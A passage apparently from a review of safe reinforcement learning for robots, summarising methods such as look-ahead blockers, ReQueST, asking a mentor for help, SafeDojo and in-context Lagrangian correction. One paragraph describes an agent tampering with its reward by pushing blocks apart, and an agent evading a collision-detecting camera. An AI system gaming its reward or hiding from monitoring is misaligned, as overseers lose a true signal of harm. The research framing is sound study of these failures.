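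This experiment comes close to the full approach because it combines a learned model, a planner under supervision and a policy initialised from the planner's plans. However, the safety came from the blocker rather than from a constraint in the planner, and the policy later learned by trial and error. Even in a world with only 16 squares, the best method had seven catastrophes.

A blocker that judges one action at a time may intervene too late. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) therefore simulate several steps of the current policy in a learned model before each action. Four classifiers, trained on human labels, estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each simulated step. If the highest average estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over and searches for a safer action. Otherwise the policy acts. The policy continues to learn by reinforcement learning rather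 than by imitating the planner.

In one simulated task, a puck had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Its top speed was 0.025 units per step and it could slow down by only 0.002 per step, so it needed about 13 steps to stop from top speed. A blocker without look-ahead failed, while Xu and colleagues' method had almost no catastrophes. As with SMBPO, the engineer still has to know roughly how early a danger becomes unavoidable.

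Labelling took three to five hours per task. The researchers kept it that short by starting some episodes close to the obstacle and hiding the penalty from the agent so it would not learn to stay away. Neither method would be acceptable with a deployed robot, though the researchers suggest existing accident records could serve the same purpose.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most current robot learning systems rely on a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and choose the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the policy, and keeps human takeover as a last resort. This saves labour, but the supervisor's behaviour also changes with each update.

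### Labelling imagined accidents

A learned model lets people judge dangerous behaviour that has never happened. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested a method called ReQueST in a simulated 3D world, where an agent had to collect apples without falling off a cliff. It works as follows:

1. People explore the world by remote control and try to stay safe.
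2. A dynamics model learns from the recordings to predict what the agent will see.
3. The model generates videos of imagined episodes. People draw a curve under each one to show how good or bad every moment is.
4. A reward model learns from the curves. The algorithm then searches for imagined episodes that this model rates especially high or low, and people judge those too.
5. A planner uses both models to control the agent.

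People spent 160 person-hours exploring and 10 judging. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a model-free agent, and all of ReQueST's falls were mistakes by the people exploring. When the researchers removed the recordings that contained falls and trained everything again, the agent was about as safe as before. The model-free agent fell more than 900 times even in its best case, but it learned to collect all three apples, while ReQueST averaged two.

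Another version of the world tested whether an agent would tamper with its own reward, which depended on the distance between two blocks. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart to earn a permanently high reward and collected hardly any apples. The ReQueST agent did collect apples, because its reward model was based on human judgements instead of the blocks. A deployed agent could similarly tamper with its cost signal, for instance by staying out of view of the camera that detects collisions.

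Rahtz and colleagues set out three assumptions. First, people must be able to explore safely and thoroughly, which may be impossible in a task such as helicopter aerobatics. Second, people must be able to recognise unsafe states, but future systems might tamper in ways that people can't detect. Third, most dangers must come with some warning. An agent can learn to stay back from a cliff because it can see the edge before reaching it, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

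ReQueST uses a learned model and a planner, without imitation. Its learning happens before deployment, so it doesn't show how to update an agent afterwards. The planner also executes 50 actions before it plans again, which takes about 0.8 seconds in this environment. That is a long time for a robot that works near people.

### Asking for help

People could also supervise only when the agent asks. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this can work. In each round, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the aim is to maximise the product of these probabilities. To have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds, the agent needs a chance of about 99.999% in each round.

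The agent may ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then give an algorithm whose regret and rate of questions both provably approach zero as the number of rounds grows, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard theory of online learning. Thus, if an agent could learn a class of policies when mistakes are harmless, it can also do so when they are catastrophic, provided that it can ask for help.

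This is more encouraging than Cohen and colleagues' theorem about agents that never stop exploring, but an agent can keep asking questions even as the rate falls. An agent that asks 1,000 times in its first million decisions and 10,000 times in its first hundred million is asking less often, but it still needs a mentor to be available. The robot must also be able to wait for an answer, which is impossible for a car about to hit something.

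### Improving the policy inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids trial and error in the real world by improving robot policies inside a learned video model. The policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A policy first learns from collision-free demonstrations. It then proposes 16 action sequences for each situation, and the video model predicts the result of each. One network scores progress on the task and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. A Lagrangian method updates the policy to increase progress while limiting the predicted risk.

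On a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target, SafeDojo's policy completed 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 39% for the starting policy and 45% for SafeVLA, a model-free constrained method. When the obstacles were in places not used for training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA tied at just under 50%. On real Franka robots, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts at five tasks, and 70% without a collision, the best result of all the methods tested. The paper advises caution because the number of trials was modest.

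All the unsafe examples came from simulation. For the real robots, the team added only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so no robot had to hit anything to provide training data. However, the risk limit is loose, because it caps the average risk over the 16 most dangerous steps of a sequence at 0.2. A sequence with three steps of certain contact and no other risk averages 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the limit in the model doesn't prove that the policy is safe in deployment.

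SafeDojo tests a learned model and imitation of demonstrations, but it doesn't use a planner to choose the robot's actions.

### Adapting without changing the weights

A policy can also adapt while its weights stay fixed. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a teacher that is exploring. The teacher searches for a hidden goal or speed limit, taking more risk when it has more of its safety budget left, and then uses what it has found. At deployment, the transformer receives the history of its own actions, rewards and costs as input. As this history grows, the transformer's behaviour changes much as the teacher's did.

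A correction called A-Lag makes costly actions less likely:

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}$$

where ĉ is the predicted immediate cost. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, λ = 2 reduces the probability of the costly one from 50% to 12%. A-Lag updates λ after each episode like an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. λ starts at zero, so there is no correction in the first episode.

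In simulated tests on new tasks, A-Lag had a lower average cost than the uncorrected policy in all five environments, but a lower final reward in four. It still exceeded the budget in 14% to 18% of episodes in the four environments with wheeled, sliding or running robots. For the four-legged Ant, A-Lag had half as many violations as the uncorrected policy, but they exceeded the budget by about 12 units on average instead of 6. Kwon and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee staying within the budget.

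A policy with fixed weights can still change its behaviour as its history changes, so testing has to cover the histories it may encounter as well as the situations. Engineers can, however, undo the adaptation by erasing the history. The method still needs a person or a system to report the cost after deployment. A-Lag adjusts λ only between episodes, and a robot in continuous use may not have separate episodes. The paper tests imitation of an exploring teacher, without a learned dynamics model or a planner.

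### In the field or in simulation?

Some researchers think learning in deployment is achievable. *Position* (2026) argues for it because frozen policies degrade as the world changes. Cao and colleagues argue that a system with a world model can adapt in only a few trials, and their robot arm did improve quickly. Rahtz and colleagues call ReQueST "plausibly a general-purpose solution" to one version of the safe exploration problem. They reason that people can judge imagined accidents, but they leave its use on real robots to future work.

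Other teams keep the risky part of learning out of the real world. *SafeDojo* explains that a single unsafe contact can damage the robot or its surroundings, and the RSGF-RL team trained its humanoid and drone entirely in simulation. The main objection to relying on simulation, raised by Saunders and colleagues, is that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and tasks involving people are the most safety-critical. A video model learned from recordings has the same weakness if the recordings don't show how people react to the robot.

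Engineers can combine the two positions by releasing a frozen policy, collecting data as it works, improving a copy inside a learned model and testing the copy before it replaces the original. The robot never runs an untested update, but it adapts only when engineers release a new version. If a floor becomes slippery on Monday and the next release is on Friday, the robot needs a fallback that detects the change and slows the robot down until then.
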